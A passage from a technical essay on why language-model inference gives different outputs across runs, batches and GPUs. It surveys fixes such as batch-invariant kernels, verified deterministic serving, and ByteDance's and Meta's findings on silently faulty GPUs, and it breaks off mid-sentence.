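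Atil and colleagues then ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, and the results were deterministic. The hosted copy had not repeated its text for any of the college mathematics questions. This suggests that the service caused the variation, although they could only speculate about how. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in December 2025 under a new title that placed the problem in the hosting, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*.

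More recent work finds the same gap between hosted and local models. In *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, Rover, Siqueira and colleagues ran 4,104 tests on eight models, using five commercial providers and a local machine. The models summarised scientific abstracts and extracted facts from them at temperature 0. Hosted models reproduced their output 22.1% of the time, and local models 95.6%.

Consistency varied widely among the hosted models. DeepSeek Chat gave matching answers 80% of the time when extracting facts. The figure for Perplexity's Sonar was between 1% and 10%, but Sonar searches the web before it answers, so the model may have received different text each time. The local models were also much smaller than most of the hosted ones. To compare the same model in both settings, Rover and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on their own machine and through a hosting company, Together AI. They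 attributed the inconsistency to the complexity of large production systems rather than to cloud hosting itself.

In a follow-up test, even the local copy of Llama wrote identical summaries for only eight out of ten abstracts. The variation in the other two came from what Rover and colleagues call a warm-up effect on the first repetition. They do not explain the effect, but a program that stores values from the first run and reuses them later could produce it.

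*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, made as a check before the main experiment. Models revised their answers over several rounds of feedback, using greedy decoding in BF16. When the software processed one case at a time, a repeat run produced the same words in every round of every case. Processing four at a time changed Llama's output in seven of eight cases, and the researchers abandoned this faster method.

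How much this matters depends on the use. The hosted answers in *Same Prompt, Different Answer* rarely matched exactly, but they scored above 0.97 out of 1 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that the text of greedy outputs differed in about 1% to 7% of cases, and that a language model used as a judge rated over 99% of the outputs equivalent. A person reading a summary may not notice such differences, but a program that expects an exact format might fail. A few answers could also contain a changed number even if the average similarity is high.

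### Why current models are harder to test

All these tests set the temperature to 0, which many of the newest models don't allow. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports attempts to control the temperature of reasoning models in June 2026. OpenAI's interface returns an error for such requests, which the author confirmed with GPT-5.5. DeepSeek accepts the setting for its reasoning model R1 but says in its documentation that it has no effect. When the author sent R1 the same prompt twice with the temperature set to 0, the final answers were the same and correct, but the working differed. R1 was probably still sampling, so the difference doesn't show whether its arithmetic varied between runs.

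The same problem affects tests that use default settings. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) sent 200 identical requests to each of several commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, without specifying a temperature or seed. The providers do not disclose their defaults, so such a test can measure how varied the answers are but cannot separate the effects of deliberate randomness from those of rounding. All the requests also fell within three minutes on one morning, so the test could not cover the range of traffic a service handles over a day.

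Providers' own statements are still useful evidence. *GYROval* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that even at temperature 0 "results will not be fully deterministic". *GYROval* attributes this to batching rather than floating-point arithmetic, but batching affects the results only because floating-point arithmetic rounds.

### A date that looked like a hardware fault

A repeat test is valid only if every run uses the same input, and the person running it may not see the whole input. Chat software wraps each message in a template before passing it to the model. Cooper and colleagues found that the template for Llama-3.2 also inserts the current date. When a series of tests ran past midnight, the prompts contained different tokens from then on, although the questions were the same.

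One of the three models that Cooper and colleagues tested has a template that adds the current date to the prompt. Some GPUs did their share of the work on one day and some on the next, so the change of date looked like a difference between GPUs. Up to 37.6% of prompts gave different outputs on different GPUs in comparisons that would otherwise have shown no divergence. The date also produced false differences between seeds, and it affected both the ordinary system and the ones designed to repeat exactly. Cooper and colleagues then fixed the date for all the results they reported. Differences between GPUs in ordinary BF16 inference remained widespread, so the date did not account for all of them.

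The simplest protection is to record the exact tokens that enter the model and check that they match before comparing the answers. Rover and colleagues did nearly this by storing a digital fingerprint of every prompt. But a fingerprint covers only what the tester sends. If a commercial service then adds a date, an instruction or a search result, nobody outside the company can check whether two inputs were the same. Some of the variation in hosted models may therefore come from changed inputs, and it's impossible to tell how much from the published match rates.

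The model can change too. *the name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one advertised model name that led to systems with different instructions, safety filters and serving software. In its test, 36 of 100 decisions changed between runs, but the temperature was 1, so sampling must account for some of the changes.

A test can also miss variation. On a quiet server, every request may run alone and repeat perfectly, as the single cases did in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. The same server might give different answers an hour later, when it is busy. Repeating a prompt twenty times in a row tests the service only under the traffic of those few minutes.

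### What the tests cover

These experiments do not all test the same property, which is why their results can look contradictory:

| Experiment | What changed between runs | Kind of determinism tested |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, one multiplication | Nothing | Run-to-run, for one operation |
| Thinking Machines, 1,000 answers | Batch on the server | Batch invariance and user-visible |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPU type, number of GPUs, batch size | Cross-hardware and batch invariance |
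| Fu and colleagues | Neighbouring requests | Batch invariance, on four chips separately |
| Cooper and colleagues, same GPU | Seed and make-up of the batch | Batch invariance |
| Cooper and colleagues, different GPUs | GPU type | Cross-hardware |
| Atil and colleagues; Rover and colleagues, hosted | Unknown conditions at the provider | User-visible |
| Atil and colleagues; Rover and colleagues, local | Nothing intended | Run-to-run |
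| *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* | One case at a time or four | Run-to-run and batch invariance |

The results are fairly good evidence for run-to-run determinism when a model runs alone on one machine. They are strong evidence against batch invariance and cross-hardware determinism in ordinary BF16 inference, and against user-visible determinism on most of the hosted services tested. Fu and colleagues found that chips from two makers vary by similar amounts, but those chips may still produce different bits from each other. Experiments of this kind cannot test determinism on paper, because every run happens on a machine that adds numbers in some particular order.

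The evidence is weakest for closed frontier models, the strongest commercial models, whose weights and servers only their developers can inspect. Outsiders can compare these models' answers, but they cannot hold the batch, the hardware or the full input fixed. The controlled studies mostly used models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Thinking Machines tested the much larger Qwen3-235B, but reported on only one prompt.

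Agents that act over many steps are also largely untested. Rover and colleagues included a three-turn conversation in which each new request also contained the model's earlier answers. But they wrote the follow-up instructions in advance, so a changed answer could not change what the model had to do next. A real agent's answer can change its next step. If the refund agent looks up an order in one run and escalates the case in another, the software carries out different actions, and the next prompt contains different results. The revision loop in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* repeated perfectly over several rounds when it ran alone, so feedback by itself does not prevent repeatability. But that loop did not involve web pages that might change, other agents, or a database that an earlier run might have altered.

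## Systems built to make inference repeat exactly

Engineers can remove most of the variation that these experiments measured, usually by giving up some speed. Working systems that keep the order of additions fixed show that most of this variation comes from software designed for speed, and that it can be avoided even on GPUs using floating-point arithmetic. The slowdown ranges from a few percent to a factor of ten, depending on the method and the load.

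### Batch-invariant kernels

To make a model batch-invariant, Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations that add up lists: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. The other steps in a forward pass work on one number at a time and need no change.

Normalisation keeps the numbers at each position at a similar overall size. The kernel divides each entry in a row by the square root of the average of the row's squared entries. Usually, one core adds up the squares for a whole row. If there are more rows than cores, each core takes several rows in turn, and the order of addition within a row stays the same. When a batch is small, a fast kernel splits rows between cores so that none stands idle, which changes the order of addition and can change the result. The batch-invariant kernel never splits rows. This leaves some cores idle, but a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

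Matrix multiplication follows the same principle, with each sum computed on one core and no split-K. Tensor cores have separate instructions for blocks of different sizes, and each instruction may add numbers in a different order. Fast kernels switch to a smaller instruction when the batch is small. Thinking Machines instead compiled one configuration and used it for every batch size, which wastes computation when, for example, the instruction handles 256 rows and the batch has 32. The kernel ran about 20% slower than cuBLAS.

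Attention is harder because it sums over earlier positions in the text and can put stored and new positions in different groups, as in the example of 80 stored and 48 new positions. The batch-invariant version writes new values into the store before the attention kernel starts, so the kernel always reads one continuous sequence.

When a model generates one token at a time, each request has only one new row, so a kernel that never splits the sum leaves most of the GPU idle, and the delay is serious on a long text. Ordinary kernels choose a number of parts and make them equal, so 1,000 positions in four parts gives 250 each. Even if the number of parts is always four, the breaks can move. If the server reads a text up to position 1,200 in one pass, the parts end at 300, 600, 900 and 1,200, so the sum for position 1,000 breaks at different points than if the server had computed that position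 last and alone. Thinking Machines instead kept the size of the parts constant. With parts of 256, the breaks always come at 256, 512 and 768, and only the last part varies in length.

Thinking Machines measured the slowdown on Qwen3-8B, a smaller model than the one that had given 1,000 identical answers. On one GPU, Qwen3-8B normally took 26 seconds to write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than normal. Thinking Machines had put little work into speed. The developers of SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, later cut the slowdown to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

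Single operations can slow down much more. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, timed the Thinking Machines kernel on one multiplication from Llama-3.1-8B and found that its top speed was 63% lower than cuBLAS's. *CoRun* (2026) reports an overhead of up to 36.2 times for batch-invariant matrix multiplication, with more overhead for longer sums.

Better engineering seems able to recover most of this loss. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek says it replaced cuBLAS throughout with another library and mostly gave up split-K. It reports that its multiplications then matched or beat the performance of ordinary split-K in most major cases. For attention, it wrote two kernels. One handles each text on a single core, and the other spreads a text over several cores when too few texts remain to fill the chip. Both add in the same order, so switching between them changes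 no bits and preserves batch invariance.

### Who offers exact repetition now

SGLang has a deterministic mode, and vLLM, another widely used open-source serving program, has a batch-invariant mode. DeepSeek says it built batch-invariant kernels for its V4 models from training through inference, and that they add minimal overhead. In the documentation quoted earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic promise customers less than exact repetition. Gond and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that deterministic inference was largely confined to debugging and verification.

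Developers also want repeatable inference for reinforcement learning, where one program has the model write answers and another recomputes the probabilities of the same tokens to update the weights. If the two programs round differently, the update uses slightly wrong probabilities. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a recipe known to be fragile. With ordinary software, its reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 between steps 299 and 500. When both programs gave bit-for-bit identical results, training stayed stable and the reward reached 0.843.

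The modes in vLLM and SGLang do not always do what their names suggest. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested version 0.28.0 of vLLM and 0.5.19 of SGLang by comparing complete lists of logits. In one test they changed the batch. In another they compared the logits from generating an answer token by token with those from reading the same finished text in one pass. Each program can use either of two attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 or one written in the GPU language Triton. The table gives the number of comparisons that matched in every bit:

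| Software and mode | Llama 3.1 8B, batch (of 296) | Llama 3.1 8B, generating or reading (of 384) | Gemma 3 4B, batch (of 296) | Gemma 3 4B, generating or reading (of 384) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 177 | 53 | 70 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 296 | 384 | 193 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 296 | 384 | 242 | 192 |
| SGLang, default | 156 | 59 | 81 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 296 | 384 | 206 | 5 |
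| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 296 | 3 | 256 | 3 |
| Vosti | 296 | 384 | 296 | 384 |

In both programs' special modes, changing the batch no longer had any effect on Llama, but it still affected Gemma with both kernels. Some of Gemma's layers attend only to a window of recent positions, and FlashAttention 3 checks the longest text in the batch to determine whether it needs to apply the window. The result also affects how it divides the work, so one user's long text can change the last digits of another user's logits. Qin and colleagues do not call this a bug, and a change in logits often doesn't change the text. But anyone who needs exact repetition has to test the mode with the model they intend to run.

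Vosti, in the last row, is Qin and colleagues' serving program. Their computer-checked proof, about 65,000 lines for an engine of about 14,000 lines, shows that neither scheduling nor stored values can change a request's logits. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Vosti generated tokens faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but finished a simulated workload more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

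Xin and colleagues, who also tested both modes, argue that the modes are slow because they keep a single conservative kernel for each operation. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once selected, and the batch affects their results only because the software uses it to select kernels and their settings. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, the software uses the number of tokens in the batch to find the nearest row in a table of kernel settings. Their system, Detent, finds the smallest set of values through which the batch can influence such choices and fixes those values before the server starts.

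On a 70-billion-weight Llama model and a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, each running on four H100s, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, depending on the workload. The built-in modes in vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time. The largest of these figures came from overloaded servers where requests were piling up. When Xin and colleagues lowered the load until the queue stopped growing, the built-in modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the cases they report. Detent's speed depends on traffic staying roughly as expected. When the Qwen model read long documents, settings tuned for short chats took more than four times as long as the right settings.

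In the same study, the variation had little effect on accuracy. Xin and colleagues gave the Qwen model 1,319 school maths problems under three different loads. With standard SGLang, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. With the deterministic mode, neither changed. Accuracy was between 93.5% and 94.2% in every case.

Sampling needs a separate fix. SGLang derives the random numbers from the seed in a way that should not depend on the batch, but in Xin and colleagues' tests this worked only if every request in the batch used the same kind of sampling. When one other request used greedy decoding or a different sampling rule, seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests. Detent avoided this by accepting only one kind of sampling.

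### Fast answers with a check afterwards

LLM-42 keeps the ordinary kernels and checks their output later. It relies on the fact that most GPU kernels give a row the same result at any position in the batch, as long as the total batch size stays the same. A second computation that always uses the same batch size will therefore repeat exactly, even though the first did not.

Gond and colleagues explain the procedure with a window of four tokens:

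1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it freely with other prompts, so the first token of the answer, token 0, already repeats.
2. The model generates tokens 1, 2 and 3 at full speed, in whatever batches the traffic produces.
3. The same model then takes tokens 0 to 3 as input in one pass of fixed size, and this pass yields its own choices for tokens 1 to 4.
4. If the two versions of tokens 1 to 3 agree, the server accepts them and also keeps token 4. If they disagree at token 2, say, the server keeps token 1, takes token 2 from the checking pass, discards the rest and continues from there.

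The user sees only tokens that have passed the check. Each checking pass adds at least one token, so the procedure cannot get stuck. Even when the tokens match, the values that the fast run stored for attention may differ in their last digits and change a close decision later, so the server overwrites them with the values from the checking pass.

Checking takes little time because the model can process many known tokens at once, whereas it has to generate new ones in sequence. Longer windows take less time per token to check, but each disagreement then wastes more work. The server had to redo 6.8% of its tokens with 32-token windows and 46% with 256-token windows. Gond and colleagues check short windows from several requests together, which keeps most of the advantages of both short and long windows. In their throughput tests, the server redid at most 11% of tokens, and often far less than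 1%.

LLM-42's main advantage is that it slows only the requests that need exact repetition. With eleven requests running at once, standard SGLang produced 931 tokens per second. When one of them required determinism, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all eleven, and output fell to 415 tokens per second. LLM-42 produced 911 in the same situation.

LLM-42's advantage shrinks as more requests need checking, and newer systems have outperformed it in some tests. Xin and colleagues moved LLM-42 to a recent version of SGLang, where it ran within about 1% of its original speed on live traffic. Even with only 2% of requests checked, its median response time was 15 to 20% longer than that of Detent, which made every request repeatable. When processing a fixed set of long documents, LLM-42 was slightly faster if no more than a fifth of them needed checking. Detent's developers made the comparison,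 but they also report the tests that favour LLM-42.

A simpler approach is to give the ordinary kernels the same shapes every time. *CoRun* processes each prompt separately, then pads every generation batch with dummy rows to a fixed size. *BlockLock* likewise fixes the size and layout of the batches that contain protected requests. Neither needs new matrix-multiplication kernels. All these systems serve text models. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) measures the same dependence on the batch in image generators and reports no known equivalent fix that has been evaluated for them.

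### The same answer on different chips

Batch-invariant kernels do not make an A100 and an H100 produce identical results, because tensor cores of different generations add numbers differently. Yuan and colleagues, who ran the twelve-set-up experiment, proposed a remedy called LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 to save memory, converts each weight matrix to FP32 just before use and does all the arithmetic in FP32. The order of additions still varies, but the resulting differences are so small that they rarely change a token.

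Cooper and colleagues point out two weaknesses. Generating text is mostly limited by how fast the GPU can read weights from memory, and LayerCast's multiplications read the full FP32 copy, which is twice as large as the stored weights. And LayerCast only makes disagreement unlikely. When Cooper and colleagues ran seven multiplications through it on three chips, not one gave the same bits on all three. Their own system, ReproFuse, also computes in FP32 but converts the weights inside the multiplication kernel, so that only BF16 numbers travel from memory. It follows four rules, and they tested each by switching it off:

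1. *Standard arithmetic only.* ReproFuse avoids tensor cores and uses the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, which follow IEEE 754 and so round identically on every chip. With this rule, the nine multiplications that had differed between chips on tensor cores matched bit for bit on all three, but those typical of text generation took about 2.4 times as long.
2. *No automatic tuning.* Many programs time several kernel settings on the local GPU and keep the fastest. In this test, the same search picked the same settings on all three chips for only three of nine multiplications. Repeating it on one chip changed one of the choices, because nearly equal settings traded places. ReproFuse fixes the settings in advance for each matrix shape, at a typical cost of 1.4%.
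3. *Ordered splits.* ReproFuse splits a long sum into parts, but the number of parts depends only on the length of the sum, and the kernel always adds the partial totals in the same order. On five of six multiplications this was between 1.9 and 5.6 times as fast as not splitting at all.
4. *No dependence on the batch.* For batches of up to 64 rows, neither the settings nor the splits depend on the number of rows. At 65 rows a different configuration takes over, and the bits change.

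The first rule is easy to break by accident. PyTorch has a switch meant to stop FP32 multiplications from using the lower-precision tensor-core format. Cooper and colleagues had turned that format off, but the switch had no effect on kernels written in Triton, which gave exactly the tensor-core result until the programmers specified the arithmetic for each operation.

They then ran three models on four sets of problems with greedy decoding. GSM8K contains school maths problems and GPQA-Diamond graduate-level science questions. The table gives the percentage of problems on which at least two of the three chips (A100, L40S and H100) produced different text:

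| Model | Test | Ordinary BF16 | LayerCast | ReproFuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | GSM8K | 88.86 | 0.15 | 0 |
| | MATH500 | 93.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| | AIME 2024 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 100 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 66.64 | 0 | 0 |
| | MATH500 | 79.60 | 0 | 0 |
| | AIME 2024 | 86.67 | 0 | 0 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 30.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 70.81 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
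| | MATH500 | 83.60 | 0 | 0 |
| | AIME 2024 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 99.49 | 0.51 | 0 |

LayerCast accounts for nearly all the improvement. ReproFuse removes almost all of what is left and runs 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

The 0.08% is one problem out of 1,319, the exact tie on the H100 described earlier. Cooper and colleagues traced it to the attention kernel in the model's first layer. The kernel's inputs were identical on all three chips, but its output on the H100 differed by about 0.00000006, and the difference grew through the later layers until it decided the tie. ReproFuse fixes the order only for multiplications by weight matrices. Attention, normalisation and sampling still run on the usual kernels, which may differ between chips.

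Because of the same gap, the zeros mean only that the text was identical, and the logits often still differed. ReproFuse's logits matched in every bit at 98.4% of positions between the A100 and the L40S, but at only 9.6% between these chips and the H100. On the H100, then, ReproFuse still depends partly on differences being too small to change the text, as LayerCast does everywhere. Exact agreement would also require a fixed order in the remaining kernels.

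### Reproducing a GPU's bits without a GPU

Badash and colleagues designed Hawkeye for auditors who want to check that a company ran the model it says it ran. The program reproduces tensor-core multiplications on an ordinary processor, and in tests it matched every multiplication of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices.

Hawkeye finds the order in which a chip adds by using numbers that cancel, much as Yang and colleagues did with cuBLAS. It gives a group of products very large values that sum to zero, keeps the other products tiny, then repeats the multiplication with the group set to zero. The two results match only if the chip adds up the group by itself first. Hawkeye tries every possible group of the 16 products in a small multiplication to find which ones the chip combines first. It then runs further tests to determine how many digits the chip keeps, and how and at which points it rounds.

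*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) extended this from multiplication to the other steps of a language model. GPUs compute exponentials and square roots with special circuits whose results can differ slightly from the correctly rounded value. These errors are the same every time, so Cankaya recorded the exponential circuit's output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table. The resulting program reproduced parts of Qwen3-4B layer by layer. It correctly predicted every bit of 71 million intermediate numbers for an attention block reading 4,000 tokens. For the other main type of block, it was exact on four types of NVIDIA chip.

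This is direct evidence for the first part of the claim. If someone without a GPU can calculate exactly which bits a GPU will produce, chance can play little part in the computation. Whoever does the calculation needs to know which kernels ran, though. NVIDIA's library sometimes uses undocumented kernels on short texts, and Cankaya could not yet reproduce those.

Cankaya also found that unmodified vLLM produced bit-for-bit identical results when the chip type, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size were the same. The text of the other requests in the batch made no difference. A company could therefore keep its fast kernels and record the batch size at each step so that someone else could repeat the computation later.

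Cankaya found atomic additions in a kernel for models whose weights are stored as integers, although Thinking Machines and Gond and colleagues both say that a forward pass uses none. Repeated runs of Qwen3-8B gave different results with that kernel but identical results with another kernel for the same stored format.

### Integer arithmetic

A model can store its weights as integers but still compute with floating-point numbers. The kernel that failed to repeat converted the stored integers back into floating-point numbers before adding them. If the additions themselves use integers, their order doesn't affect the result, because integer sums need no rounding. This holds even when a total grows too large and wraps around, as a car's odometer does. A model that used only integers would give the same bits on any correctly working chip, for every kernel and batch size.

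The rest of the model is harder to compute with integers. Softmax needs exponentials and normalisation needs square roots, which rarely have whole-number answers, so a developer has to choose an integer approximation for each and use exactly the same one everywhere. Activations, the numbers passed between layers, also have to be scaled to fit the available range, and the choice of scale can make one input's result depend on the others in its batch. Xin and colleagues warn of this with FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, because some software picks a single scale from all the activations in a batch. One unusually large activation then changes the rounding for the whole batch. An integer format with a shared scale would have the same problem. Using a separate scale for each token, or a scale fixed in advance, avoids it.

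In such cases the mathematical function itself depends on the batch, so no order of addition can remove the batch's influence. Qin and colleagues mention another example, in which some mixture-of-experts models limit how many tokens each sub-network accepts, so one user's tokens can take places that would otherwise go to another user's.

### Fixed software and healthy chips

Each of these guarantees applies to a particular configuration. Cankaya saw no change on an A100 between versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's basic GPU software, but moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the numbers inside a Qwen model by 1 to 5%. Detent's outputs match only for the same model, engine version, number of GPUs and tuned settings. A provider that updates its software every few weeks can repeat outputs exactly between updates and still be unable to reproduce last month's answer, unless it keeps the old version.

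A result can repeat exactly and still be wrong. Qin and colleagues note that a program that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition of determinism. Their proof covers the order of operations and assumes that the compiler translates the kernels faithfully and that the GPU executes them correctly. ReproFuse depends on each chip following the IEEE standard, and Hawkeye depends on each chip behaving like others of its type.

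Chips without defects seem to meet these conditions. Cankaya got identical bits from different A100 cards rented from two companies. A defective chip can break all of these guarantees even when the software is unchanged, because it can do the additions in the prescribed order and still get one wrong.

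## How often the hardware and its software compute wrongly

Defective chips are uncommon. The parts of a GPU are all slightly noisy, yet healthy GPUs of the same type produce identical bits while carrying out trillions of operations a second. The methods that make this possible also explain where it fails.

### How noisy parts give exact results

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) starts with a design that fails, in which a circuit represents a picture by voltages, from 0 volts for black to 1 volt for white, with shades of grey between. The signal passes through a chain of circuits that copy it, each with a slight error. Because every voltage stands for some shade, the next circuit cannot distinguish an error from a slightly different picture, so the errors add up and the picture blurs.

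Digital circuits use only two values. Any voltage below a low threshold counts as 0, any voltage above a high threshold counts as 1, and engineers keep settled signals out of the gap between them. They also hold outputs to stricter limits than inputs. Suppose an input below 0.3 volts counts as 0, but a circuit that outputs 0 must stay below 0.1 volts. Noise of up to 0.2 volts on the wire then has no effect, and the next circuit again outputs less than 0.1 volts, so each step removes the noise from the step before. Heat, neighbouring wires and small manufacturing differences cause noise, but engineers can estimate how large it gets and set the thresholds to allow for it.

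Voltages also take time to change, and they pass through the gap as they do. A clock signal therefore determines when the chip's registers, which store bits between steps, take in new values. As MIT OpenCourseWare explains, engineers make the clock period longer than the time a signal takes along the slowest path between two registers plus the time the receiving register needs a steady input. If these times are 0.50 and 0.05 nanoseconds, the clock can tick at most about 1.8 billion times a second. Signals may arrive in any order between ticks without affecting the result.

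Stored bits need separate protection, because a disturbance can flip one long after it was written. Error-correcting (ECC) memory stores extra check bits. A simple version adds three check bits to four data bits, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Each check bit is set so that it and its group of data bits contain an even number of ones. The groups are *a*, *b*, *d*; *a*, *c*, *d*; and *b*, *c*, *d*. If *a* flips, the first two checks fail and the third passes. No other single flip causes this pattern, so the memory can flip *a* back. Real memories use longer codes based on the same principle.

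ECC protects stored numbers but does not check the arithmetic that produced them. If a faulty adder outputs 5 for 2 + 2, the memory stores the 5 with valid check bits.

None of this depends on whether the underlying physics is deterministic. *Determinism* (Lee, 2021) argues that determinism is a property of models, meaning mathematical descriptions, and not of physical systems. Lee's earlier paper, *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives digital logic as an example. Heat and crystal defects make a chip's physics partly random, yet chips follow their deterministic description billions of times a second for years. Physical theories also do not establish whether the world is deterministic, since Newton's laws allow more than one outcome when three billiard balls of unequal mass collide at the same instant, and quantum physics has a deterministic interpretation.

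A stray particle can flip a bit and change a chatbot's answer. Even if the universe is deterministic and earlier events made the flip inevitable, the same prompt can still give two different answers, because the particle was not part of the prompt. If the universe is random, voltage thresholds still keep nearly all the randomness from changing any bits. In either case, an engineer needs to know how often real chips depart from their description.

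### How chips fail

Alpha particles and other radiation can leave enough charge in a circuit to flip a bit. Engineers call this a *soft error*. It doesn't damage the circuit, so the same computation will almost certainly come out right the next time.

Errors from marginal timing are less random. A signal that needs almost the whole clock period to reach its register may arrive on time until the chip gets hot or its supply voltage dips. It then arrives late, and the register stores a wrong value. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research that identifies marginal timing as the major source of silent errors in ordinary processors.

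Chips can also have manufacturing defects, and they wear out. A defect may hold a wire permanently at 0 or 1, and ageing can slow a circuit path until its signals arrive too late. Such faults can recur repeatedly on the same chip, though often only under particular conditions.

Many faults do no harm because nothing uses the affected value. In other cases the hardware corrects the error, or detects it and stops the program. The remaining cases are *silent data corruption*, in which the chip outputs a wrong result and gives no warning. Rounding differences from adding numbers in a different order do not count as corruption, because the chip still performs each addition correctly.

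### ByteDance's 23 defective GPUs

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has published an unusually detailed record of silent faults in AI hardware. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 GPUs that had silently corrupted data in the company's clusters for training language models. Thirteen were found because training runs crashed or behaved strangely, and the other ten because they failed offline tests based on real workloads.

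The faults looked like software bugs. In one case, a GPU made an error while a program for training a mixture-of-experts model was calculating how many tokens each sub-network would receive. The program stopped later, at a line of code that was correct. In another case, engineers started ten runs from the same saved state on the same cluster. The loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, jumped in six of the runs, but at varying points. A bug in the code would normally have caused the jump at the same point each time.

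Zheng and colleagues measured how often each chip failed by replaying the workload that had triggered the alarm, with the same inputs and order of operations. The failure rate ranged from one replay in 100 million (0.000001%) to every replay. Even at a rate of 0.01%, finding one defective GPU by repetition alone would take almost three times as much computation as the whole training run.

Whether a chip failed also depended on the kernel. The first fault appeared in matrix multiplication on four of the 23 GPUs, in a mixture-of-experts kernel on another four and in attention on three. Zheng and colleagues tested the four with multiplication faults in several number formats. FP64 is a 64-bit format, TF32 is the 19-bit tensor-core input format mentioned earlier, and INT8 uses 8-bit integers:

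| GPU | FP32, ordinary units | FP64, ordinary units | BF16 and FP16, tensor cores | TF32 and INT8, tensor cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| 3 | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |

All four chips multiplied correctly in BF16, so a test in that format, which most language models use, would have missed their faults. ReproFuse, which gets matching results across chips by using FP32 on the ordinary units, would have relied on the circuits that failed in three of the four. Integer arithmetic was no more reliable on two of them. Zheng and colleagues suggest that circuits for higher precision fail more often because they are larger, but four chips are too few to establish this.

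The numbers being multiplied also mattered. In an FP32 test of three defective GPUs, two gave wrong results for every range of input values. The third failed only for certain ranges, and its results were off by less than 0.001 on average. An error that small may disappear in later steps, or it may carry through them without producing any value that looks unusual.

The usual monitoring data, such as temperatures, clock speeds, error registers and ECC error counts, did not distinguish the defective GPUs from healthy ones. Recording intermediate values in detail even lowered the error rate on two of the defective GPUs, probably because the extra work changed the timing.

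About 25% of the faults appeared in testing before the GPUs went into service, another 25% in the first two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. A thorough test on delivery would have missed about three quarters of them. Once a GPU had begun to fail, its error rate usually rose. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that the cause was electrical resistance drifting under long, intensive use. The published timeline covers only about a year, so older chips may behave differently.

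### Why exact repetition exposed the faults

ByteDance compared several ways of finding defective GPUs. GPU-Burn, which runs heavy multiplications in a loop, found 20% of them, and standard hardware diagnostics found 30%. The best offline test, a program that searches for inputs likely to expose faults, found 37.5%.

The company's own system, SDCHunter, is based on exact repetition. ByteDance fixes the random seeds, the kernels and the order in which GPUs combine their results, and does so in normal training as well as during diagnosis. When something looks wrong, SDCHunter finds the faulty GPU in two stages:

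1. It divides the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data and compares short fingerprints of the numbers that pass between stages of the model. A mismatch narrows the search to a group of GPUs. Training can resume without that group.
2. The suspect group and a healthy group repeat the same step, this time with a fingerprint for every intermediate result. The first difference identifies the kernel and the GPU.

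Comparing the halves works only because healthy GPUs give identical bits. In ordinary training, harmless differences can hide a small fault. When Zheng and colleagues repeated a run without these controls, changing the number of GPUs shifted the loss more than a defective GPU did. With the controls in place, any difference between the halves points to a fault. Deterministic training changed the time per step by less than 0.01%, whereas most deterministic modes for inference add far more time. One likely reason is that the batch size seldom changes in training, so the kernels need not be batch-invariant.

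SDCHunter found 100% of the confirmed defective GPUs, but this figure is partly circular because a defective GPU that every method missed would not be counted. For the same reason, the other methods' true detection rates may be even lower than the published ones. When Zheng and colleagues inserted artificial faults, SDCHunter detected 91% of them.

All this evidence comes from training. Inference runs on the same kinds of chip and shares many operations, such as matrix multiplication and attention, so some of these GPUs would presumably have corrupted a chatbot's answers too. They might have done so for longer before anyone noticed, because inference has no training loss whose sudden jump could reveal a fault.

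### One device in a thousand

Zheng and colleagues do not state how many GPUs ByteDance was running, so their 23 cases do not give a rate. In July 2025, Meta published an estimate of about one silent data corruption fault per thousand devices. The historical figure for soft errors was about one per million devices, and Meta attributed the increase to denser circuits in AI chips.

Meta's estimate does not mean that one computation in a thousand is wrong. The faults are concentrated in a few chips, and those chips differ enormously in how often they fail. The share of wrong computations is roughly

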